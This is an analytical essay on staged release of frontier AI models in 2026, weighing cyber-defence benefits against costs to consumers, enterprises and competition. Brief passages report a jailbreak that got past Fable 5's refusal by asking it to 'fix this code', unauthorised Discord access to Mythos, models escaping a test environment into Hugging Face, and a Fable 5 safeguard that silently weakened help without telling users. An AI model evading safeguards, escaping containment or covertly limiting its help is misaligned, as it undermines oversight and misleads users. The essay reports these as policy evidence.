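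Both calculations start when a patch exists, which may be weeks after the restricted stage begins. Software companies and researchers usually allow 90 days between finding a flaw and publishing it. Only 63 days passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, and GPT-5.6's 13 days were less than the average time to patch one serious bug.

Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. With AI tools, attackers now need only hours to turn published details into a working attack, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). A wave of patches during the restricted stage can endanger owners who are slow to install them, even if only the partners ever have access to the new model, because attackers can study the patches with older models. Temporary protections can help. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (29 November 2026) reports that OpenAI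 and Cisco have released a free tool, Shirudo, that blocks the behaviour a Linux flaw depends on while the owner works on the patch.

### What the developer learns

Anthropic learned from its partners that finding flaws was no longer the slow part of the work. In June it said it would gradually shift its support towards reporting flaws, fixing them and getting patches installed. In October it released a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the findings themselves. Anthropic might not have learned from its own laboratory tests how badly reports would pile up.

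Partners are less useful for learning about misuse. Anthropic chose organisations that build or maintain critical software, and they use the model to defend it, so their ordinary work reveals little about what criminals would try. Outsiders paid by Anthropic carried out the more than 1,000 hours of attacks on Fable 5's safeguards. A developer can hire such attackers without making customers wait for a partner programme to finish.

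A small restricted stage can reveal common faults but will probably miss rare ones. In 100,000 conversations, a developer will almost certainly see a fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000, but has only about a 10% chance of seeing one that appears in one in a million. The developer will still have to watch for rare faults after general release.

### Whether institutions used the time

Some institutions changed their practices after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

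Public institutions took longer. Gold Eagle opened 35 days after the public release of Fable 5, so it was not ready during the restricted stage, which was supposed to give institutions time. Gold Eagle's creators may still have benefited from the warning, but a developer can warn them without withholding a model for months. OpenAI told the public about Astra's possible cyber abilities in August, before anyone outside the company could buy it.

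Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, which gave institutions a rough deadline. That deadline may have been too late, because three months later OpenAI announced that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber. Astra's public version had safeguards, so attackers did not gain its full abilities on that date. But a hospital that had planned to finish preparing in spring 2027 would have had good reason to hurry.

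### Is staging superfluous?

Zach Stein-Perlman argued in a LessWrong post that staged release is unnecessary for a careful developer if two conditions hold. The first is that a new model is only slightly more capable than existing ones. The model then lets the public do little that they could not already do, and a restricted stage has no large jump in capability to make more gradual.

The second condition is that the developer's other precautions work. Its tests must bring out the model's dangerous abilities, with a margin in case they miss something. Its safeguards must withstand attack, and it must monitor users' requests and fine-tuning data. If all this works, a restricted stage protects against a danger the developer has already dealt with.

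Stein-Perlman did not think developers had met the second condition. He was also writing before models had shown warning signs of dangerous capabilities, and he expected staging to matter more once even a fairly small advance could make catastrophic misuse possible.

Events in 2026 undermined the first condition. The number of flaws Mozilla discovered rose tenfold between two models released a few months apart. The size of the jump depends on the measure. In AISI's simulated company network, Mythos Preview completed only about 38% more steps on average than Opus 4.6, but it sometimes finished the whole attack, which matters more to a company under attack than the average number of steps.

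According to Anthropic, no developer had good enough safeguards in the spring, so developers did not meet the second condition either. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore made sense on Stein-Perlman's own terms.

His argument concerned models that stay on the developer's servers, so open-weight models are a separate exception. Testing them under restricted access matters even when they improve only modestly on the previous model.

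His argument fits the November release of GPT-6.2 Astra much better. OpenAI had already run cyber filters on a public model, so a partner stage would probably have added little in that category. Astra's new High level for AI self-improvement was a larger change, but restricting customer access would have done little about it. Together, the cases favour a restricted stage after a large jump in capability or when the safeguards are new, and no such stage when both the capabilities and the safeguards are familiar.

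### What staging cannot reach

Someone who stole the weights could use a model without joining any partner programme. Outsiders can also reach a model through partners' access. The security company Propelex (2026) writes that a group of Discord users gained unauthorised access to Mythos during its early preview, though it gives little detail.

The risk of leaked access grows with the number of partners. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking access. The chance of at least one leak is then about 22% with 50 partners and about 63% with 200. Admitting more defenders leads to more repairs, but it also makes the restriction less reliable. Details of unpatched flaws can leak too. Hackaday describes two cases in October in which this happened, one of them because someone sent a batch of Linux bugs to a public mailing list.

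A partner's employee might also misuse the model deliberately. Security checks and records of use make this easier to detect, but the misuse may look just like legitimate work. One way to reduce the risk is to share the model's findings without sharing the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic began letting business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive the results. These customers can't direct the model to attack someone else's network, but they have to keep the list of their own weaknesses secret until they have fixed them.

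Staging one company's model also does not restrict a rival model of equal ability. Other researchers are already finding some of the same flaws. According to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts internet traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. Attackers have their own tools too. Help Net Security reports that Amazon found a group linked to China had used AI agents running on Cairn, a free framework for security testing. The agents failed to break into university servers for almost a day, then got in through a previously unknown flaw they found in a medical imaging program. The operator had given them little more than a list of targets and a goal.

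Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers get comparable abilities elsewhere. If a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards on day 40 of a 90-day stage, the remaining 50 days protect almost nobody from that ability. The delay may even hurt defenders who are still waiting for access.

Finally, the developer's own staff keep using the model while the public waits. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally 42 days before it announced any restriction. In February, it was using an early version to search open-source software for flaws, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a copy of text that Anthropic published in May. This use helped defenders, but it also meant that Anthropic was using a model with dangerous cyber abilities before any outside partner had tested it.

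A restriction on customers can't stop a model from escaping its developer's test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July when they broke into Hugging Face. It also can't slow a developer's use of the model to build its successor. A longer restricted stage may even increase this second risk, because it gives the developer more time to use the model for research before rivals and outside researchers can study it. Limits on internal use have to start before the restricted stage, with a review like the one Anthropic carried out before its staff could use Mythos Preview widely, and continue for as long as the model runs inside the company.

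## What does delay cost consumers and enterprises?

While a model is restricted, everyone outside the partner group keeps using older ones. Most consumers get slightly worse help for a few more weeks. An enterprise can lose more, because its product plans, contracts and software may depend on when the new model becomes available.

### Consumers

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a release in which selected partners could use GPT-5.6 first, through the API and Codex (OpenAI's coding tool), and ChatGPT users would get it later. ChatGPT users waited 13 days. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, calls GPT-5.6 the first US frontier model to reach the public through a government access process.

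ChatGPT users still had older models in the meantime. Someone who wanted help with a polite email probably lost nothing, but a user trying to understand a diagnosis before a doctor's appointment might have got a worse answer, and the new model would have come too late for that appointment. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happened.

The restriction also covered two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as about as good as GPT-5.5 at half the price, so the public had to wait for general ability similar to what it could already buy at twice the price. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, warns against restricting low-risk systems because of worries about frontier ones. That warning may apply to Terra, but all three models improved strongly on a test of cyberattack skills when given more time to reason, so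 officials had some reason to look at the cheaper ones too.

Delay also widens the gap between insiders and the public. A bank that is a trusted partner may have a better model than a customer disputing a charge with it. If AI progressed twice as fast, a 60-day restricted stage would leave the public twice as far behind. Voters and most journalists judge AI by the models they can try, so they may underestimate what the strongest ones can do.

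Consumers can gain from the wait too, if their bank or hospital uses the time to repair its software, though the repairs can cause minor disruption. CNA's *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* reports that banks might have to take their systems offline more often to fix the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

### Enterprises

Companies plan AI products months ahead, so the uncertainty of a delay can matter more to them than its length. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) says that a 30-day government review could shift the dates of projects that depend on a new model, but that many businesses might accept a modest delay for better security. Companies can plan around a 30-day delay if they know about it in advance.

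GPT-5.6's customers had no such date. Altman told staff he hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks after the preview began, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called to warn it not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. If OpenAI wasn't sure which agencies had to approve the release, its customers could hardly set a launch date.

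Suppose a company was building a customer-service assistant that summer. It could finish the product with GPT-5.5 and later pay to repeat its tests and rewrite its instructions for the new model, or it could hold the product back without knowing for how long. Either option would cost money, and a firm release date would have made the choice much easier.

Corporate software buyers may benefit from a federal review. Lisa Falzone, the president of a security company, told TechTarget that going through one could become a sign of trust in a vendor. But buyers would need to know what the reviewers examined, and the government has not published its framework.

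A company may also lose business to a rival that gets the model first. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies had GPT-5.6 when the preview began. Their head start was only 13 days, but Mythos Preview's partners had much longer. Anthropic says these partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both of which compete with security firms that had no access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It is still unclear whether early access won the partners any customers.

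### Customers who lost Fable 5

The most detailed complaints come from customers who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its release. The Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic could not separate them from its other users, so it shut the model down for everyone.

Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* reports that a research group in India led by Suvrankar Datta dropped its plan to test Fable 5 on medical benchmarks it had built and went back to Opus 4.8. Aryan Grover, who runs a company that makes AI agents for lawyers, expected the government to restore Americans' access first, which would have left his team competing using a weaker model. In *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, Willing (2026)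 quotes a British member of parliament who said that UK hospitals had been piloting the model. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* quotes the head of the security company Indusface, who complained that a tool people had paid for and were running in production disappeared within 90 minutes.

*Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) reported on 2 July that Fable 5 had returned with new guardrails and limited access. Customers had therefore been without it for up to 20 days, somewhat longer than the public waited for GPT-5.6.

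But losing a model is worse than getting it late. Customers waiting for GPT-5.6 had not yet built anything on it, while Fable 5 customers might already have moved work to it. Akshat Jain, another Indian founder, told Mint it was a blessing that the shutdown came after only three days, because after a month companies would have assigned teams and budgets to Fable. So the shutdown is poor evidence of how much an ordinary staged release hurts customers. It may even support staging, since a company could reasonably prefer to wait two weeks for a model that is less likely to be withdrawn.

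The shutdown also drew attention to companies' dependence on one supplier, a weakness that an ordinary mistake can expose too. Business Today's *“Never put all your eggs in one basket,” fintech CTO warns* describes how Anthropic wrongly suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, a financial technology company, for over 15 hours. Belo lost access to its integrations and past conversations during that time. Its chief technology officer wanted a second supplier afterwards, but said that staff would need training on both platforms and that maintaining the connections would be hard.

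Some companies already divide their work among AI providers, including Astroyogi, an Indian astrology service, which told Mint that it sends different tasks to different providers. This protects against delays as well as shutdowns, because a company that already uses two providers can try whichever new model comes out first. A small company may not be able to afford to use several providers, and it may also have new legal work to do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking the nationality of AI users.

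### Who is left out

A developer that can admit only a few dozen partners has good reason to start with the largest software companies. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the patch benefits. But some of the organisations with the most to lose from an attack then have to wait for access.

The harm from delay is most obvious for small firms. In May, only a handful of the largest US banks had Mythos Preview, according to CNA. Smaller banks also lacked the computing power to use it, and it cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best widely available model at the time. Large banks shared some of their findings, which helps smaller banks with common software but not with programs that only one of them uses.

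Local utilities had a similar complaint. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reports frustration among companies that supply or run the systems controlling water, energy and transport. These systems are hard to patch because their owners can't easily switch them off and often depend on the manufacturer to fix ageing equipment. The owners probably need more warning than a software company, but they got less. Anthropic said that power, water and healthcare were among the sectors poorly represented in the first group, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (2026). It announced more partners from those sectors on 2 June, eight weeks after the launch and a week before Fable 5.

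Independent security researchers have trouble even applying for access. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), a page on a personal website, says that Mythos 5.1 has no self-service sign-up and that organisations must ask through their account team at Anthropic or a cloud provider. Researchers who work alone usually have no account team. Academics may have one through their university, but a small laboratory might still struggle to meet security rules written for a bank.

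Foreign customers face a further barrier because a developer that wants to give them access may still need the US government's approval. According to Financial Express, India briefly had access to the Mythos models before the June shutdown and then had to negotiate to regain it. TechCentral reports that the government first allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 only to some "trusted" US organisations. As of September, mythos.one still listed Mythos 5.1 as available only to organisations in the United States. Indian hospitals use much of the same software as American ones, so this restriction may do less to protect patients than to protect American secrets.

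### Who should pick the customers?

OpenAI accepted the government's request to restrict GPT-5.6 but argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders and foreign partners. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* quotes Altman as saying that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

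Customers could not tell how to qualify for access. The Indian Express's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI sent the government a list of names and received feedback, but that the criteria were unclear. OpenAI's announcement said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation.

Altman's complaint was about selection. OpenAI did not object to phased release itself, and in its announcement said it was phasing the release because of the size of the model's advance and uncertainty about how people might use it. Altman also said publicly that he thought the government shared most of OpenAI's goals and was doing a good job overall in a difficult situation.

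The administration had reasons to get involved. It believed a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments and criminals had the model, according to Kundu (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Officials may also know things about a customer that OpenAI doesn't, such as that a foreign intelligence service has broken into the customer's network.

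A broader argument concerns who should make decisions that affect everyone. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, points out that companies do not get to decide how much pollution may enter a child's drinking water. Vesti.bg, which relayed his comment from *TIME*, also quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who doubts that government involvement can be avoided.

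The two sides of the Fable 5 dispute disagreed about how much risk a jailbreak posed. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that raised serious security concerns. He argued that if Fable's guardrails fail, its users have access to Mythos. About 100 security professionals replied in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that the jailbreak involved asking the model to "fix this code" after it had refused to review the code for security issues. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

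The government's case justifies tests and security conditions, and perhaps a right to object to particular customers. It is a weaker reason to require officials to approve each customer on a list. If officials know that one company is compromised, they can block it without deciding which of its competitors gets the model first.

Somebody still has to decide who gets access, and developers' choices are open to the same complaint. OpenAI says the companies that signed up early for its own cyber programme included Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. In principle, it wants to rely on verification instead of hand-picking, because it considers it neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

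### The cost to biology research

On 16 April, OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that it said was much better than publicly available models at chemistry, biology and experimental design. Only organisations with strict internal controls can use it. A disease researcher whose employer does not qualify has to work with a weaker model that may also refuse legitimate questions.

Many chatbots refuse to say which mutations make the COVID virus spread more easily. James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, called such refusals frustrating but thought they were the right decision. His view deserves some weight because the refusals hinder his own industry.

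GPT-Rosalind reduces this problem for researchers who qualify, since trusted access removes some of the refusals that all users of earlier models faced. But deciding who qualifies is difficult. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says it is harder to define a legitimate researcher outside US institutions. A scientist studying an outbreak in a poorer country could therefore have a strong need for the model but struggle to qualify for access.

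The benefit of the restriction is also harder to estimate than in cybersecurity. Batalis notes that people are known to want cyberattacks and to carry them out, but there is no comparable data on biological attacks. Even if such attacks are rare, one could kill enough people to outweigh the harm from years of slower research. Without better estimates, a developer should at least count the legitimate researchers it turns away and ask what those researchers were trying to do.

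### What a 13-day delay costs

Suppose a developer expects a new model to add $10 billion a year to its revenue. The figure is invented. For scale, OpenAI reported revenue of about $2 billion a month in March 2026, according to *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026). If the extra revenue comes in evenly, a delay of 13 days, the same as GPT-5.6's, defers:

$10 billion × 13/365 ≈ $356 million

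Much of this money may arrive later. The table divides it by what customers do while they wait, using shares that are also invented.

| What customers do | Share | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the work until the model is out | 60% | $214 million | The developer is paid 13 days late |
| Buy from another developer | 25% | $89 million | The developer loses the sale, but the work gets done |
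| Never do the work | 15% | $53 million | The developer loses the sale and the customer loses the result |

At an interest rate of 10% a year, receiving $214 million 13 days late costs less than $1 million. The developer permanently loses the other $142 million. It could lose more if the model's successor still comes out on the planned date, because the delayed model would then have less time as the developer's best product.

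Users' losses differ from deferred revenue because revenue measures only what customers pay. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* examines how the gains from AI are divided among developers, the firms and workers that use or compete with the models, and consumers. If users value the work at three times its price, they lose $107 million on the work that never gets done, after subtracting what they would have paid. That is less than a third of the $356 million in deferred revenue. If they value it at ten times its price, they lose about $480 million, which is more than the deferred revenue.

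Revenue can overstate the loss from a delay because customers can use other models. 24tv.ua's *Пользователи массово отказываются от лучших продуктов Anthropic в пользу дешевых аналогов* reports data from the payments company Ramp on 70,000 US businesses. Their spending on Fable 5 levelled off at 11% of what they spent on Anthropic's tools, as they kept it for the hardest tasks and used cheaper models for routine work. Delaying a flagship model therefore leaves most of a typical customer's work unaffected, though the June shutdown may have discouraged some businesses from adopting Fable 5.

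Revenue can also understate the loss. People who use a free chatbot add nothing to subscription revenue, however much the answers help them. The error is even greater when a new model is cheaper. A company that spends $1 million a year on GPT-5.5 could save half by switching to Terra, if Terra did the job equally well with the same number of tokens. Waiting 13 days would cost that company about $18,000 and earn OpenAI the same amount, so a regulator that looked only at revenue would count the delay as a gain.

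### Ways to lower the cost

Releasing a version with the dangerous functions blocked helps the most people, because consumers and ordinary businesses get nearly everything they want without waiting. The main drawback is that safeguards can refuse legitimate requests. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios that Fable 5 would refuse some legitimate security work at launch. OpenAI warned GPT-5.6's partners that the model's safeguards might block legitimate requests or pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation.

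Even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Users whose requests are wrongly blocked need a quick way to appeal.

Users also need to know when a filter has affected them, so that they can at least try another tool. Fable 5 had a safeguard that weakened its help with building frontier AI models without telling the user. Jonathon Ready, a developer who trains small AI models for his travel app, objected to it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). He accepts that it may affect only 0.03% of developers, as Anthropic estimated, but says he could no longer tell whether a bad answer came from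 a model error or a hidden rule.

The Mythos 5 code scans that Anthropic began offering in August partly get around the problem of refusals, because customers receive the findings without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how security companies can also build the model into their products under the same restriction. Those products might reach a small hospital that no developer would choose as a partner. But a tester who needs a working attack to prove that a flaw is real can't get one this way.

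A developer can give access to many more people by verifying accounts than by choosing users individually. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* reports that OpenAI prefers this approach to restricting cyber models to a small group of approved partners. According to daily.dev, a site that summarises technology news, OpenAI's programme was growing to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and users at the top level must let OpenAI retain their data. Retaining data makes misuse easier to detect, but a security researcher may not want another company to hold details of unpatched flaws. Identity checks also cannot show what someone intends, and they favour people with a recognised employer.

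A developer can also open access to enterprises before consumers, since businesses are easier to check. Anthropic did this with its Mythos 5 code scans, which it first offered to customers on its Enterprise plans. The public benefits indirectly when a hospital or a bank improves its services, but consumers wait longer for direct access, as do sole traders and small firms that use consumer accounts. Giving enterprises access first also adds to the advantages large companies have over small ones, so the developer should offer a simple way for a two-person business to qualify.

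Fixed end dates don't shorten the wait, but they take little effort to set and help companies plan. A company that knows it will get a model on 1 September can schedule its tests and staff training for that week. Like any hard maximum, a fixed date can push a developer to release a model before its safeguards are ready. If the developer misses the date, customers will trust the next one less. A fixed date can also prolong the delay unnecessarily if the testers finish on day 10 and everyone still waits until day 30. Developers would do better to publish a latest expected date, release the model sooner if it is ready, and announce any extension at least a week in advance with the reason.

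## How does staged release affect competition between developers?

A developer that stages a model's release loses part of its lead unless its rivals have to wait too. Suppose a developer finishes a model 90 days before its closest rival finishes an equally good one. If the leader holds its model back for 42 days and the rival releases immediately, the lead shrinks to 48 days. If both have to wait 42 days, the lead stays at 90 days.

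The table adds two cases in which both developers follow the same rule but the leader still loses ground.

| Invented case | Leader's release | Rival's release | Leader's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | Day 0 | Day 90 | 90 days |
| Only the leader waits 42 days | Day 42 | Day 90 | 48 days |
| Both wait 42 days | Day 42 | Day 132 | 90 days |
| The leader waits 42 days and the rival 14 | Day 42 | Day 104 | 62 days |
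| The rival finishes a weaker model on day 20, below the threshold | Day 42 | Day 20 | None, 22 days behind |

A rival might need only 14 days because it comes second. By then, the leader may have shown which safeguards work, and its partners may have fixed the worst flaws that such a model can find. In the last row, the leader has the stronger model, but for 22 days customers can buy only the rival's.

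When a developer stages every model, each launch comes 42 days later than it otherwise would have. These delays don't add up, because the developer's researchers keep working on the next model while partners try out the current one. The developer's lead over an equally fast rival that never waits therefore stays at 48 days. A pause in training can set the developer back further because it may delay every later model, and a second pause adds to the first.

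### Why developers want common thresholds

Companies are interested in common rules largely because every developer would then wait equally long, as in the example. In their November post for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman complain that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

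Anthropic seems to have a similar worry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's October share prospectus as saying that it will accept embedded evaluators even if other developers don't, but that other measures to slow frontier development have to apply across the industry.

Even with a common threshold, some developers may have to wait longer than others. The most capable model will usually cross the threshold first, so its developer may at first be the only one that has to wait. Shortening the staged period for familiar dangers would make sense for safety, but it would also favour developers that reach the threshold later.

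The leader can also keep using its model for research while customers wait. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to AI itself, WPXI reports. The estimate is uncertain. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches, the newsletter that published *Same Song, New Ticker*.

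If AI does speed up research this much, a leader with a restricted model loses 42 days of sales but no research time. Staging could therefore reduce the leader's commercial lead without reducing its technical one.

Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, although it exempts safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work and has not said that anyone checks. The Blaze (2026), relaying Axios, reports that the US government's unpublished framework also limits use of a model by the developer's staff during the 30-day review. If that is right, a review would slow the leading developer's research as well as its sales, which would give a developer a stronger reason to decline the review.

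### What waiting cost in 2026

In October 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially, including the restriction of Mythos. According to Constantin, he wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He also said rivals sometimes used Anthropic's strict biology safeguards as a selling point against it.

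The claim about Mythos is plausible. If the lead was four months, the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 were about half of it. But "several-month" is vague, and Amodei had reason to emphasise the sacrifice because he was answering a critic.

Anthropic's sales show no obvious loss from the delay. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, quarterly growth was 145% in the second quarter of 2026, when the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public for most of the quarter. Growth fell to 45% in the third quarter, after Fable 5 came out. thezvi links the slowdown to unpopular Opus models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and problems with retaining Fable users' data. Data retention, a safeguard against misuse, may have lost Anthropic more business than the delay did.

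Anthropic's revenue might have grown even faster in the spring if Mythos had been on sale, but the company was short of computing power. iPress.ua's *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes Mythos as a large and expensive model that arrived when Anthropic could barely meet demand for its existing products. A developer whose servers are already full loses few sales by delaying a model that needs even more computing power.

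Anthropic's IPO prospectus warned investors that safety measures might slow the company's progress relative to competitors with fewer constraints. It also warned that pauses in training could delay revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). These warnings do not show that Anthropic had lost business, because companies have legal reasons to list anything that might go wrong, and Anthropic's list of risks ran to about 94 pages.

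According to the prospectus, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months and its successor arrives on schedule, a 63-day delay shortens that period by about a third.

OpenAI gives no figure for the "real competitive cost" of its September pause, and it has a reason to emphasize that cost because it wants shared standards. The pause interrupted development rather than restricting a release, so it is weak evidence of how much a restricted release would hurt a developer competitively.

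Google kept releasing models while OpenAI and Anthropic held some of theirs back. Google claimed that the last of its four autumn releases, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker (2026), a site hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google probably benefited from OpenAI's cancelled October launch. But it had also restricted one of its own models, Argon, which thezvi described as still under evaluation after Anthropic filed its prospectus, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released strong models in November. This evidence doesn't show how many customers moved to Google.

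Anthropic's share price is even harder to interpret. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, and closed at $106.45. It would be a mistake to conclude that investors welcomed the delay or thought it cost nothing:

- The shares had already risen by about 11% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).
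- MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was about to add Anthropic, so funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares whatever their managers thought of the essay.
- Investors already knew from the October prospectus that Anthropic had delayed training by more than a month.

The essay also covered many subjects besides the delay in training. Even without the other influences, the share price could not have shown what investors think of staged release.

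### Open-weight rivals

Open-weight models limit how long a restricted stage can be useful. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that they trail closed models in performance by about four months. If the lag is 120 days, a 75-day restricted stage would end 45 days before attackers could download a comparable model, while a 180-day stage would continue for 60 days after that point.

Good safeguards can preserve the defenders' head start after the closed model is released to the public, because they keep ordinary users from using its dangerous capability. But those safeguards lose much of their value once anyone can download an equally dangerous model without them.

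The lag may differ between abilities. In October, about six months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Anthropic wants the government to review open models too, so it has an interest in making them look dangerous. If the comparison is right, the 63-day delay still gave defenders time that attackers without access did not have, but restricting the original Mythos indefinitely is harder to justify. Newer versions may still have abilities that no open model offers.

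Open models also compete for customers. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. But Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Many customers seem to use open models for cheap, routine work and pay for closed ones when the task is harder. A developer that delays its flagship model may therefore lose fewer sales to open rivals than one would expect from the traffic figures.

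That could change as open models improve. Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index, only two months after OpenAI began releasing Astra. A single index is weak evidence that two models are equally useful, but customers may rely on it when choosing a model.

An exemption for open models, like the one in the US framework, makes the competitive problem worse. If an open and a closed model had the same cyber ability, the closed one would go through a government review and a partner stage, while the open one's developer could publish it immediately. A closed developer four months ahead of its open-weight rivals would lose half its lead in a 60-day stage. A common threshold could not restore that lead, because those rivals would not have to wait.

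The exemption also rewards developers for publishing weights, the one kind of release they cannot reverse. The market leader would rarely do this because that would give away the product it sells. A developer in third or fourth place has less to lose and might gain attention by releasing an open model while the leaders wait.

OpenAI has argued that talks on international standards need to cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Covering both would suit OpenAI commercially, but it would also close the safety gap that the US exemption leaves.

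### Competition from China

The same arithmetic applies to competition between countries. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 60-day stage would use up a third of a six-month lead or a sixth of a 12-month lead. If Epoch's four-month figure is more accurate for the strongest Chinese open models, the stage would use up half the lead. Amodei and Epoch may be measuring different things, so it's unclear which estimate a regulator should use.

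Delaying public release for 60 days doesn't make a model easier to steal, because a thief can try to copy the weights as soon as the model exists. This counts against the usual objection, set out in The Blaze, that a pause gives China time to steal American technology and overtake the United States.

A restricted stage may slow some Chinese developers. They can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, which requires access to the stronger model. If a company needed 120 days with an American model to copy it, a 42-day restricted stage would delay both the public release and the copy by 42 days, leaving the American lead over that company unchanged. The Blaze makes a related point against its own objection, that slower American progress would also slow China if China advances mainly by copying. But staging would not protect the American lead against a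 Chinese developer that makes its own advances.

The strategic objection is stronger against pauses in training than against staged release. During a restricted stage, American researchers can keep working on the new model's successor. Government testers and selected defenders already have the model, so any national security advantage from using it need not wait for general release. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back, including controls on chip exports, and thezvi agrees that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions.

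The commercial risk is more serious. Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese open models cost up to 30 times less than American ones and that many American companies already depend on them. A business that cannot get the newest American model might build its product on a Chinese one, and it may not want to pay to switch again a month later. The risk is greatest where the government has restricted access by nationality, because foreign customers do not know whether they will ever get the American model.

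### Small developers and newcomers

A threshold rule exempts small developers whose models fall below the threshold. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies. A start-up that builds a customer-service tool or trains a modest model for lawyers would not have to pay for tests or go through a restricted release stage.

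Khan calls the audits and tests in OpenAI's proposal a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches when it tries to enter the top tier. She argues that their effect on competition depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for compliance, and OpenAI's proposal specifies neither.

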